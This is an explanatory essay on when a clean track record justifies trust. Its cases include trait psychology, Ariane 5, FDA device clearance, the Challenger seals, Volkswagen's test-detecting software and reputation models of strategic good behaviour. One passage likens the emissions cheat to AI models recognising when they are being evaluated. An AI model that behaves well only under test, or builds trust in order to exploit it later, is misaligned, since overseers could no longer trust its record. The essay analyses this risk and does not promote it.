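The American psychologist Walter Mischel set off much of the dispute with a 1968 review of the evidence. Researchers had assumed that people would keep roughly the same rank across situations, so that the most conscientious child in one setting would also be among the most conscientious in others. Studies repeatedly failed to find this. *The Social–Cognitive Approach* describes work from 1928 in which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave schoolchildren chances to cheat and found that those who cheated in one situation often did not in another. *The Person-Situation Debate* reports that sceptics about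 traits came to claim that the correlation between a person's behaviour in one situation and in another seldom exceeds 0.30, or at most 0.40.

A correlation of 0 means that behaviour in one situation does not help to predict behaviour in the other, and a correlation of 1 allows perfect prediction. If honesty in each situation follows a bell curve and the correlation is 0.30, someone in the more honest half of people in the first situation has a 60% chance of being in the more honest half in the second, compared with 50% at a correlation of 0. At 0.40 the chance is 63%.

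Defenders of traits, notably the psychologist Seymour Epstein, replied that single acts are noisy and that averages predict much better. If behaviour in any two situations has correlation $r$, the correlation between someone's average over $k$ situations and their behaviour in one new situation is

$$\frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)\,r}}$$

With $r = 0.30$, observing ten situations raises the correlation to 0.49. The correlation cannot exceed $\sqrt{0.30}$, or about 0.55, however many situations an observer adds. At that limit, someone in the more honest half has a 68% chance of staying there. Averages predict other averages very well, but a board deciding on one transfer has to predict one act. The treasurer's record also predicts less than the formula suggests, because all 1,000 observations come from the same situation.

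Philosophers took up the dispute around 2000. In *Lack of Character*, Doris (2002) argued that behaviour is extraordinarily sensitive to circumstances. He and Gilbert Harman relied mostly on experiments about helping, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) summarises. In one, 70% of people who heard a woman cry out in the next room tried to help her if they were alone, but only 7% did if they were sitting with a stranger who ignored her. In another, 88% of people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped someone pick up dropped papers, compared with 4% of those who had not. Researchers have had trouble replicating the dime result.

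Doris distinguished stability, which means behaving the same way when similar situations recur, from consistency, which means behaving the same way across different situations that call for the same trait. He and Harman doubted only that consistency was common. They accepted that most people have "local" traits, such as honesty in one kind of setting, which would be enough to explain a treasurer's thousand clean payments.

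Some of their critics say that the experiments are artificial. In 219 surveillance videos of public aggression in three countries, at least one bystander stepped in 91% of the time, though in the average incident fewer than four of about 16 bystanders did. Other critics say that the people who failed to help were afraid of embarrassing themselves, so their behavior still reflected their psychology. Defenders of Aristotle point out that he never thought virtue was common. That may save his ethics, but it gives a board no reason to assume that its treasurer is virtuous.

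Mischel complained that readers had misunderstood his book as saying that people show no consistency at all. His later work described consistency as stable "if–then" patterns. At a children's summer camp, he and his colleagues found that one child might become verbally aggressive when other children teased him while another did not, and that children behaved differently again when an adult warned them. Each child's pattern was fairly steady, but someone who had only seen the child with adults would have known only part of it. Similarly, the board has only seen what the treasurer does when the payment is small and someone else will check it.

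More recent evidence on dishonesty gives more support for relying on track records. In *Cheat, cheat, repeat*, Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2024) gave 1,916 people three opportunities to lie for gain, up to three years apart. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied in these tasks, which included a coin toss, but such tasks can still show how common lying is in a group. If 70% of people report winning a fair toss that only half should win, then about 40% of the losers lied. The researchers varied the task and the size and kind of reward, with some people lying for money and others to get out of boring work. In most of these comparisons, people's dishonesty was strongly consistent from one occasion to another.

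The main difference from the older research is that the three situations had the same structure. In each, people could gain by lying, and the lie could not incriminate them. Thielmann told the Max Planck Society that people who have lied before are likely to lie again in similar situations, but that we should be careful about generalising from one situation to another. Both sides of the old dispute can accept this. A record is good evidence about situations with the same structure and much weaker evidence about others, so it matters a great deal whether the treasurer's past payments gave her the same opportunity as the transfer would.

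*Incentives and cheating* (Kajackaite and Gneezy, 2017) reports an experiment in which participants rolled a die in private and earned money by reporting a five. The reward for a five was 1, 5, 20 or 50 dollars, and raising it did not lead to more lying. In a second version, participants first thought of a number and then earned the money by saying that the die had matched it, so no one could catch them lying. They lied more than participants in the first version at every level of reward, and the proportion who lied rose with the reward.

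Kajackaite and Gneezy explain this with a simple rule. A person lies when

$$\text{gain} - \text{personal cost of lying} - \text{fear of exposure} > 0$$

Raising the reward increases the gain from lying, but if exposure is possible it also increases the fear of being caught, and the two effects can cancel out. For people whose reluctance to lie has a limit, honesty over small sums that someone might check is therefore weak evidence of honesty over large sums that no one will check. The treasurer's request changes both the size of the sum and the chance of a check. The amounts in the laboratory were tiny, and each participant faced only one of them, so the board can't use the experiment to estimate how many honest bookkeepers would steal a million dollars. The experiment does show that small stakes and being observed cause good behaviour in at least some people.

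A strong correlation also doesn't rule out a general change in conduct, because it measures only whether people keep their places relative to one another. If everyone became less honest as the sums grew, the correlation could stay perfect, and the treasurer could still be the most honest person in the association when she took the money.

### Software that had worked before

A machine's record can mislead in the same way as a person's, even though machines can't be tempted. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 40 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software that had flown on the older Ariane 4 without any such failure.

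The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. One of the software's functions was to align the system before launch. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that if controllers stopped the countdown at the last moment, they could restart it without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the function, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have common software. The investigators presumed that the engineers had thought it unwise to change something that worked well on Ariane 4.

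During those 40 seconds, the software repeatedly converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit one, which can't hold a value above 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause an error in conversions like this. To limit the computer's workload, they protected only four. They left this one and two others unprotected because they reasoned that those values either had physical limits or were far below the maximum.

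Ariane 4's path kept the number low enough, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. Nearly 37 seconds into the sequence, the number became too large, and the backup unit shut down. The active unit had identical software and failed about a twentieth of a second later. It then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight measurements and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

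The second premise, about resemblance, failed because Ariane 4's low horizontal velocity was one of the causes of the software's success, and Ariane 5 did not share it. A longer record would not have exposed the fault, because the number could not reach the limit on Ariane 4 however many times it flew. The record fitted "this software works" and "this software works while horizontal velocity stays low" equally well, much as the observed emeralds in Goodman's example are both green and grue. The investigators also did not find that anyone had hidden an earlier failure of this kind.

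The backup also gave less assurance than it seemed to. Designers had planned for random hardware faults, which rarely affect two units at once. A design error would affect both, so the second unit gave no protection against it, just as Goldman's second witness adds no evidence by repeating whatever the first one says.

The engineers could have found the problem on the ground. After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure by running the software with data from the flight. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, and nobody tested the unit against a simulation of that trajectory. In 1992 the partners also dropped a plan to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, partly because they considered the units fully qualified already.

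The Inquiry Board considered some of the arguments against including the units technically valid, but saw "a definite risk" in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the units. It recommended adding trajectory data to the test requirements and stating every restriction on a piece of equipment's use. Stating the restrictions would have shown that the Ariane 4 record held only within a certain range. The aerospace journalist Tim Furniss reported that the corrective measures could cost up to $320 million and would delay the next flight well into 1997.

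It was still reasonable to be wary of changing proven software, since rewriting it can introduce new faults. The project could have kept the code and tested it on the new trajectory, or switched the alignment function off at lift-off.

### Resemblance by descent

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can clear a new medical device for sale if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which regulators call the predicate. This route is known as 510(k), after a section of the law. *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014) estimates that 98% of devices that need review before sale take this route. Most of the others go through premarket approval, a more demanding process for high-risk devices.

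The legal test is stricter than its name suggests. The new device must have the same intended use as its predicate. If the technology differs, the FDA must find that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate and that the change raises no new kind of safety or performance concern. When Congress created the route in 1976, a House committee said the FDA should interpret equivalence narrowly where safety required it but disregard differences unrelated to safety. Applying this standard is close to checking whether the causes of past success are still present.

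Some predicates, however, have little evidence of success. Devices already on sale in 1976 could serve as predicates without going through the new review. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants, meaning later devices whose clearance traces back to them. None of the 11 had publicly available clinical data in the FDA's files. One, Mersilene Mesh, dates from before 1976 and has 183 descendants.

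Small differences can also add up. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes how device makers repeatedly win clearance for products with slightly different materials, power sources or target areas of the body, until the latest device has little in common with the first. It lists metal-on-metal hip implants and surgical meshes among the failures that researchers have attributed partly to this process. If reviewers had a 2% chance of missing a dangerous difference each time, they would have a 33% chance of missing at least one over a chain of 20 clearances, even though each comparison looked sound.

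A device can even qualify by resembling one that was recalled. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined all 156 devices from the 510(k) route that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the FDA's most serious recall category, for defects with a high probability of causing serious harm or death. The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of those (44.1%) had a predicate that also had a Class I recall.

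Recalled predicates might be just as common among devices that never had a recall, so the 44.1% alone doesn't show that they are dangerous. The researchers therefore also compared the descendants of recalled predicates with the descendants of matched predicates. Devices with a predicate that had a serious recall were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall later (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

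Part of the increase may be due to the kind of device rather than an inherited defect. A life-supporting device will probably have a life-supporting predicate, and a fault in either can kill. Matching may not have removed all such differences. But a recalled predicate would be a useful warning whatever the cause, just as a family history of heart disease is useful to a doctor who doesn't know which gene is responsible.

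The companion study, published on the same day, covered 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. About 11% of them, or 4,007, had a Class I or a less serious Class II recall. According to Schmitt (2023), in *Expert*, only 6.1% of the recalled devices had cited a predicate with a recall, so banning such predicates would have affected few of these cases. But MedTech Dive reported that devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81.2% more likely than average to be recalled themselves. Devices with older predicates were less likely to be recalled, perhaps because problems with those predicates had had longer to emerge. Unlike Kadakia and colleagues' study, the companion study did not call outright for new safeguards, and said that regulators would have to weigh several factors.

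Eric Henry, a regulatory adviser at the law firm King & Spalding, defended the route in comments to Schmitt. He said many recalls are corrections that leave the product on the market. This point has less force against Kadakia and colleagues, who counted only Class I recalls. He also said a recall may follow from a later change to a product, and the manufacturer may since have fixed the fault. That is a good reason to ask what caused a recall, and whether the new device shares that cause, before rejecting the device's predicate.

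Shapiro's defence of the route focuses more on what would replace it. He argues that full premarket approval takes too many resources to apply to thousands of moderate-risk devices a year, and that the FDA can already demand clinical data when a comparison leaves doubt. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, concluded that substantial equivalence could not ensure safety and effectiveness and that the route should be dropped. Shapiro rejects that conclusion.

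Serious recalls of cleared devices are rare overall, so they aren't evidence that most of these devices are dangerous. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, which covers 2008 to 2017, puts the chance of a Class I recall within nine years at 0.9% for devices from the 510(k) route and 5.8% for those with premarket approval. The difference doesn't prove that comparison works better than direct testing, because the approved devices are riskier to begin with. Applying the 6.4-fold increase to the 0.9% average gives a risk of roughly 6% for devices with a seriously recalled predicate, so most of them would not have such a recall themselves.

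Direct evidence has limits too. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) describes research on 193 high-risk devices that won premarket approval between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 35.2% of them had been subject to a serious recall, and most characteristics of the devices and their trials did not predict recalls. The main trials typically followed patients for six to nine months, while the median time from approval to recall was 2.6 years. If a new device really is similar to its predicate, the predicate's years of use in ordinary patients can therefore reveal things that a short trial of the new device would miss.

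The case for direct evidence is stronger when the technology is new. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that recalls of AI-enabled devices were uncommon but came soon after clearance and mostly involved products without clinical validation. Its proposals include clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data.

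The rules have changed little since the two studies of predicates. In 2023, the FDA issued a draft of its *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification*, which advises manufacturers to choose predicates without a design-related recall. The advice is not binding, and the FDA says it does not intend to change the legal standard or how it evaluates equivalence. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists the document under the heading "Under Construction" rather than on either of the agency's two priority lists. Any major change to the route would have to come from Congress.

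The FDA has finalised guidance on what happens when one company sells a clearance to another, according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on transferring 510(k) ownership*. A sale can leave a device's design unchanged but put a different company in charge of manufacturing and complaints. Similarly, when an AI agent with a good record is updated or changes owners, people have to ask whether that record still applies.

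## Near misses and failures the record does not show

"1,000 payments without fault" means only that nobody recorded a fault, though the board has been treating it as a fact about the treasurer. Her mistakes can go unrecorded in three ways. A supplier who received 50 dollars too much may have kept quiet, so nobody detected the failure. Her deputy may have noticed an error and left it out of the annual report to spare her embarrassment. Or she may have typed a wrong account number that happened to belong to a closed account, so the bank returned the money and she sent it again, and the payment was recorded as a success. People who study accidents call an event like the returned payment a near miss, because it could have caused harm but did not, at least partly by luck.

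Undetected and unreported failures weaken the list in the same way. Let $p$ again be the probability that a payment fails, $d$ the share of failures that somebody detects, and $r$ the share of detected failures that somebody reports. A payment then adds a fault to the list with probability $pdr$ rather than $p$, and the 95% upper bound from the rule of three becomes

$$p < \frac{3}{n\,d\,r}$$

The earlier bound of 0.3% assumed that $d$ and $r$ were both 1. If people detect half of all failures and report half of those, the bound rises to 1.2%. If either share is zero, there is no bound, because the list would stay clean however badly she did. The board can't work out $d$ or $r$ from the list.

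Near misses are different because the board could learn from them. Suppose the treasurer mistyped the account number on 40 of the 1,000 payments, and the bank returned all 40. Suppose also that 1 in 20 mistyped numbers belongs to a stranger's open account, from which the money would never come back. Her chance of losing any given payment is then about 4% × 5%, or 0.2%, which is twice the board's threshold for skipping the accountant's check. The chance that all 40 payments would come back was about 13%. A list that records them as successes leaves out the best available evidence of what she is likely to lose.

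### The seals on the space shuttle

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters in segments, which workers joined at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each of these "field joints", with putty to shield them from the heat. Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings.

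The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed what the two organisations did when gas touched the rings anyway. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas ate 0.053 inches into a primary ring, the deepest erosion ever found on a primary ring in a field joint from a recovered booster. Nobody mentioned it at the top-level review before the third flight. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, gave other anomalies a number in its problem-tracking system but did not give this one a number.

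After gas damaged two more joints on the tenth flight, in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. NASA accepted this margin of about 5% and kept flying.

In January 1985, a shuttle took off with its joints at 53°F, the coldest launch until then. Soot got past the primary rings in two field joints, and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time. Thiokol reported that cold made such leaks more likely and that the next flight might have the same problem, but called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable". Marshall's review received an 18-page analysis, but by the top-level review it had been cut to a one-page chart that did not mention temperature.

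Three months later, a primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed. Gas eroded it by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and went on to erode the ring behind it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, meant to stop flights until engineers had solved the problem or shown that it would not recur. He then waived it for each of the next six flights. NASA's senior managers apparently did not know about the constraint. In December, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in the tracking system, although Thiokol's engineers were still looking for a fix. One of them, Brian Russell, later said he had recommended closure because he "was asked to do it". Marshall's staff marked the problem closed five days before Challenger's last launch. Mulloy said the closure was a mistake.

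The forecast for that launch was far colder than for any before it, and the joint temperature turned out to be 31°F. The evening before, managers compared the flights on which O-rings had been damaged and saw no pattern, because damage had occurred at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F. They had left out the flights without damage, whereas incomplete records usually mislead because failures are missing. Across all flights, field joints had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

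Thiokol's engineers advised against launching Challenger below 53°F, but their managers overruled them. According to the Presidential Commission, the people who made the final decision did not know about that advice or the recent problems with the seals, and probably would not have launched if they had known all the facts.

### When survival is evidence of a margin

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist and commission member Richard Feynman attacked the reasoning that had kept the shuttle flying. Officials had cited the safe return of flights with damaged seals as evidence that the damage was safe. Feynman replied that the seals were not designed to erode, so erosion was a sign of a problem not yet understood. The amount of erosion varied from flight to flight and joint to joint for unknown reasons, and it could be much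 worse on the next flight. He compared a safe return to surviving the first shot in Russian roulette, which gives little assurance about the next one.

With one bullet in a six-chamber revolver and a fresh spin before every shot, a player has a 40% chance of surviving five shots, and the sixth is as dangerous as the first. A player who doesn't know whether the gun is loaded does learn something from surviving. If the player initially thinks one bullet and none are equally likely, five clicks raise the probability that the gun is empty to 71%. But erosion is like seeing the bullet, because once the player knows the gun is loaded, further clicks are not evidence that it is empty.

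Officials also claimed a "safety factor of three", because the erosion had gone only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in an experiment. Feynman disagreed and compared the ring to a bridge. Engineers may design a bridge to carry three times its expected load, to allow for unexpected loads and weak materials. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

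Mulloy had a better argument for a margin. Later tests showed that a ring could seal with 0.125 inches missing, more than twice the worst erosion seen in a field joint. Such tests are stronger evidence than a count of safe returns because they show how much damage a ring can take. However, they measured the margin only against gas eating through a ring. Cold could cause a different failure, in which a stiff ring doesn't follow the metal as the joint opens within a fraction of a second of ignition. In Thiokol's 1985 bench tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal, and one at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds. A ring at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

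Past survival is good evidence of a safety margin if people understand how a system could fail, know how severe the earlier conditions were and expect nothing worse next time. If a bridge has carried 40-tonne lorries for years without a crack, a 10-tonne lorry can safely cross it. The shuttle's record met none of these requirements. Its flights were not even all alike, because engineers had raised the air pressure they used to check the seals for leaks. The higher pressure could blow holes in the putty that let jets of hot gas reach the seals. Only one of the first nine flights had damage in a field joint, but more than half of the flights after the change did.

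Feynman found a similar gap between the record and what people believed about the shuttle as a whole. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, which meant NASA could launch one every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch, and at the engineers' rate there was a 79% chance that all 24 flights would be safe. The safe flights therefore favoured the managers' figure by a factor of only about 1.3. On their own, they could not rule out a 1 in 10 chance of losing the shuttle on each flight.

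A range safety officer counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that mature designs might fail 1 time in 50, and that with great care the rate might fall slightly below 1 in 100. He added that a machine with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would fly perfectly many times in a row, while a more dangerous one would show troubles and near failures long before a disaster. The 40 returned payments are the same kind of evidence about the treasurer.

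A record can also become clean because someone changes the definition of failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration counts a crack in an engine's turbine blade as a failure. Inspectors found such cracks in the shuttle's main engines, and NASA eventually decided to count only complete breaks as failures. By that definition, Feynman noted, no engine had yet failed. The technical argument for the change was that cracks take time to grow, so inspectors could replace a cracked blade between flights. But someone who knew only that no engine had failed would not have known about the cracks.

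### How accepted anomalies move the standard

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the process behind these decisions the normalization of deviance. Engineers find something the design did not allow for, analyse it, conclude that the risk is acceptable and fly again. When the shuttle returns safely, the anomaly becomes part of normal experience, and they compare the next one with it rather than with the original design. Each step can look small, but if a rule allows damage up to a fifth worse than the worst already accepted, ten steps allow about six times the original damage.

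NASA's limits did move in this way. A commissioner suggested to Mulloy that the criteria for flight had risen along with the damage, and Mulloy agreed, at least for cases where the primary ring had not sealed. NASA also continued to track only anomalies outside the experience of earlier flights, so a problem that recurred often enough could drop out of the system.

Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes the engineers looking for a cause and applying a fix after each problem, rather than simply ignoring the damage. Each safe return then seemed to confirm that the fix had worked, but the shuttle would usually have returned safely even if the fix had done nothing.

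Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, argues that people at NASA followed its rules for assessing risk and sincerely believed that the seals were safe, mainly because they thought the second ring would hold if the first one failed. They kept relying on the second ring even after NASA had officially stopped counting it as a dependable backup. Specialisation, jargon and the volume of paperwork made it hard for senior officials to see that anything was wrong. Vaughan developed this account to oppose the view that middle managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. She describes such conduct as "amoral" calculation, in which self-interest, economics or politics distorts how people weigh costs and benefits, resulting in intentional wrongdoing or harm.

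The sociologist Peter Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, finds most of this convincing but thinks Vaughan is too quick to rule out misconduct. He argues that her case too often rests on people having followed the rules, which "tends to assume what needs to be proven", because people can use rules as cover. He also points out that she had relatively little access to what went on at Thiokol, where engineers may have been more worried than her account suggests, since they took the very unusual step of recommending against a launch.

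Memos quoted by the Presidential Commission partly support Meiksins. In July 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his management that the same failure in a field joint could kill people. In October, his colleague Robert Ebeling, who managed the motor's ignition system, began a report with the word "HELP!" Evidently neither of them had come to see erosion as normal. Vaughan's account fits the managers who read summaries better than the engineers who inspected the rings. But someone who sees only the summary has an incomplete record, whether or not its writers were sincere.

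NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights, and they had come home. Vaughan sees a similar decision-making process in both disasters. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that Columbia launched when NASA staff were recording few near misses.

Software can now treat past success as evidence of safety. *Nothing fails like a history of success* discusses the 2022 outage at the Canadian telecoms company Rogers, which cut off customers during a seven-phase network upgrade. Rogers rated the first phase as high risk and later ones as medium. Its risk algorithm then lowered the rating of a further change to "Low" because the earlier changes had succeeded. The article accepts that giving credit for earlier successes is usually sensible, but the earlier changes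 were different pieces of work, and the rating did not account for how close any of them had come to failing.

### Experiments on near misses

Investigators who study a disaster know how it ended, which makes the earlier warnings look clearer than they were. Experiments avoid this problem by giving different people the same decision with different outcomes. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) reports an experiment in which students and NASA employees and contractors rated the manager of a space mission. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by chance. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and significantly lower after the failure. They considered the manager more deserving of promotion after a near miss than after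 a failure, according to the journal's summary in *Management Insights (2008)*.

Judging people by results is common, and often reasonable when nobody can see how they made their decisions. But the participants here could see the decisions, and that only luck separated the near miss from the failure. An organisation that rates its managers this way will promote some for being lucky, and their records will look as good as anyone's.

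In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley tested whether near misses change what people do next. Students operated a simulated Mars rover day by day and weighed progress against the risk of wheel damage, with payoffs that depended on their performance. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same failure data but told only some students about earlier near misses. Those students chose the riskier option more often.

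Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people who knew of a near miss felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Each safe outcome is some evidence that a hazard is smaller than people feared, but in their view learning from that evidence did not account for the result. If they are right, giving a board the correct probability may not be enough, because its members could accept the figure and still feel safe.

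People's response to a near miss also depends on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern held for people with different levels of expertise in the hazards. The treasurer's returned payments can seem to prove either that the bank catches mistakes or that the association was one digit away from losing its money.

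A later study suggests why it matters how people interpret a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, told some participants about a past hurricane near miss with no bad consequences. Others heard about a near miss with a vivid reminder of harm, or about no near miss. People who heard about the harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than those in the other two groups. Hearing about it did not change their general appetite for risk, but it made them more optimistic, which helped explain their choices.

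The storms and spacecraft in these experiments were hypothetical, so the results are better evidence of the direction of the mistake than of its size in a working organisation. But they do show that people can make the mistake without a launch schedule to meet or a dishonest manager.

### A record made for the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars also had a clean record, but not because of luck. American regulators certify a car's emissions by running it on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed schedule of speeds, and Volkswagen's diesels passed year after year. In 2014, engineers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from three diesel cars fitted with portable instruments and driven on public roads. The two Volkswagens emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so ordinary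 driving alone could not explain the excess.

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its cars to recognise an emissions test. The software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. It ran the emission controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road. Volkswagen admitted this and said that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

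The laboratory had measured these cars correctly and reported every result, but the record was incomplete because the failures happened only where nobody was measuring. In terms of the earlier formula, $d$ was zero. More tests on the rollers could not have exposed the software, just as more small payments could not expose a treasurer who is honest only up to 100,000 dollars. The road test worked because the software could not recognise it as a test. Developers of AI systems face a similar difficulty with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it.

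A treasurer could do the same without any software if she knew that the auditor always examined the March accounts. She would make sure those were perfect, and after ten years the auditor would have ten perfect months on file and no information about the other 110.

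## Good behaviour that serves a later betrayal

A treasurer who keeps only the March accounts in order will pass an audit only if the auditor checks no other month. A more patient treasurer could keep every month's accounts in order for years, pass any audit and wait for a payment worth stealing. Her record would be complete as well as clean, so the third premise of the argument from a good record would hold, but the fourth premise, that her reasons for behaving well still hold at the new stakes, would be false.

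### What a good name is worth

Self-interest alone can keep someone honest. If the treasurer's post is worth 10,000 dollars a year to her and she expects to keep it for ten more years, she has 100,000 dollars to lose. Stealing a 1,000-dollar payment would be a bad bargain, with or without a conscience. A treasurer who cares only about money steals when

$$S > e \times F$$

where $S$ is the sum she could take, $e$ is the probability that the theft comes to light, and $F$ is the value of the future dealings she would then lose. (The threat of prison adds to $F$, unless she expects to be out of reach.)

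If theft is certain to be exposed, this treasurer handles sums up to 100,000 dollars honestly and steals anything larger. Small payments could not expose her dishonesty, and ordinary self-interest is enough to explain it. Her limit also falls as she nears retirement. With one year left she has only 10,000 dollars to lose, so she would steal sums that she would have handled honestly in the previous nine years.

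Reputation can give even a dishonest actor a reason to keep its word. In *A reputation for honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) model a firm that makes a promise to each of a long series of customers, who know only whether it kept its earlier promises. The firm is either honest, and keeps its word whenever it can, or an opportunist. A customer distrusts the firm only if they think it fairly likely that it is an opportunist about to break its word. If the firm keeps its promise instead, its standing with later customers rises. This can happen only so many times before customers start to believe the promises, so a patient opportunist can profit by keeping its word.

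Honest firms sometimes break promises too. In 1992 Lincoln Electric promised to share its domestic profits with its workers, and then unexpected losses abroad wiped out the surplus. Fudenberg and colleagues find that reputation can still work in such cases, provided that when the firm makes a promise, it nearly always knows what it will be able to do. The firm must also be patient enough to value its future more than the gain from breaking any one promise. A treasurer who could gain a million dollars from one transfer, and has only 100,000 dollars to lose, does not meet this second condition.

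### Why a bad actor copies a good one

Two companion papers from 1982 analyse imitation in the case of a bully rather than a false friend. A chain store has branches in many towns, and rivals decide one after another whether to compete with it. The store could start a price war, which would cost it more than sharing the town but might scare off later rivals.

The economist Reinhard Selten had shown that this plan fails if everyone knows the store's costs. The store would not fight the last rival, because there would be nobody left to deter. Everyone can work this out, so fighting the second-last rival would deter no one either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. A rival who had watched the store fight 19 times should still expect it to give way the twentieth time.

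Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, added a small suspicion among rivals that the store is "strong", meaning that it gains from price wars. A "weak" store loses by fighting, but if it gives way even once, everyone will know that it is weak and later rivals will all move in, so it fights as a strong store would. If a rival would lose as much in a price war as it would gain from opening unopposed, even a 1-in-1,000 suspicion that the store is strong keeps rivals away as long as more than ten of them remain.

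How much rivals learn from a fight depends on how many towns are left. Say they put the chance that the store is strong at 10%. With ten towns left, either kind of store would fight, so a fight leaves the figure at 10%. Economists call this pooling: trustworthy and untrustworthy actors, or here strong and weak ones, behave alike, so their behaviour does not tell them apart. With three towns left, a weak store has less to protect and fights only a third of the time. A fight then raises the chance that the store is strong to

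$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.90 \times \tfrac{1}{3}} = 25\%$$

If a rival stays away, the others learn nothing, because the store had no chance to give way.

In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) found much the same behaviour in a model where the store always loses by fighting. This happens as long as rivals can't rule out that the store follows some simple rule, such as always fighting. The longer the store expects to need its reputation, the more it will spend to build one, and it starts sharing markets as the end approaches. Milgrom and Roberts mention the "fighting ships" that shipping lines used against new competitors in the early twentieth century, though they concede it is hard to tell whether the price cuts were meant to deter later competitors.

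An opportunistic treasurer pays the bills to look honest for the same reason that someone weak fights to look strong. She keeps paying them as long as she has more to gain from looking honest than from stealing the money she currently controls.

### Sobel's friend and enemy

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied a person who must repeatedly decide whether to rely on someone whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. That other person may be a friend, who wants the decisions to go well, or an enemy, who wants them to go badly. An enemy has reason to act like a friend at first, because doing so brings better opportunities later. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, write that such partnerships last "until someone cashes in".

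A version with only two decisions shows when that happens. Each has a right answer, yes or no with equal probability, which an adviser knows. The decision maker can commit fully to either answer or hedge anywhere between them. Committing fully to the wrong answer loses everything at stake. The loss is proportional to the square of the distance from the right answer, so hedging in the middle loses a quarter of the stake. The adviser is either a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who wants to make the losses as large as possible. The decision maker is 90% sure that the adviser is a friend, and learns after each decision whether the advice was true.

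It is easiest to work backwards:

1. At the second decision, an enemy has no reputation left to protect and lies. A decision maker who is still 90% sure goes nine-tenths of the way toward the advice and loses $0.9^2 = 81\%$ of the second stake.
2. If the enemy already lied at the first decision, the decision maker ignores the second piece of advice, hedges in the middle and loses only 25%.
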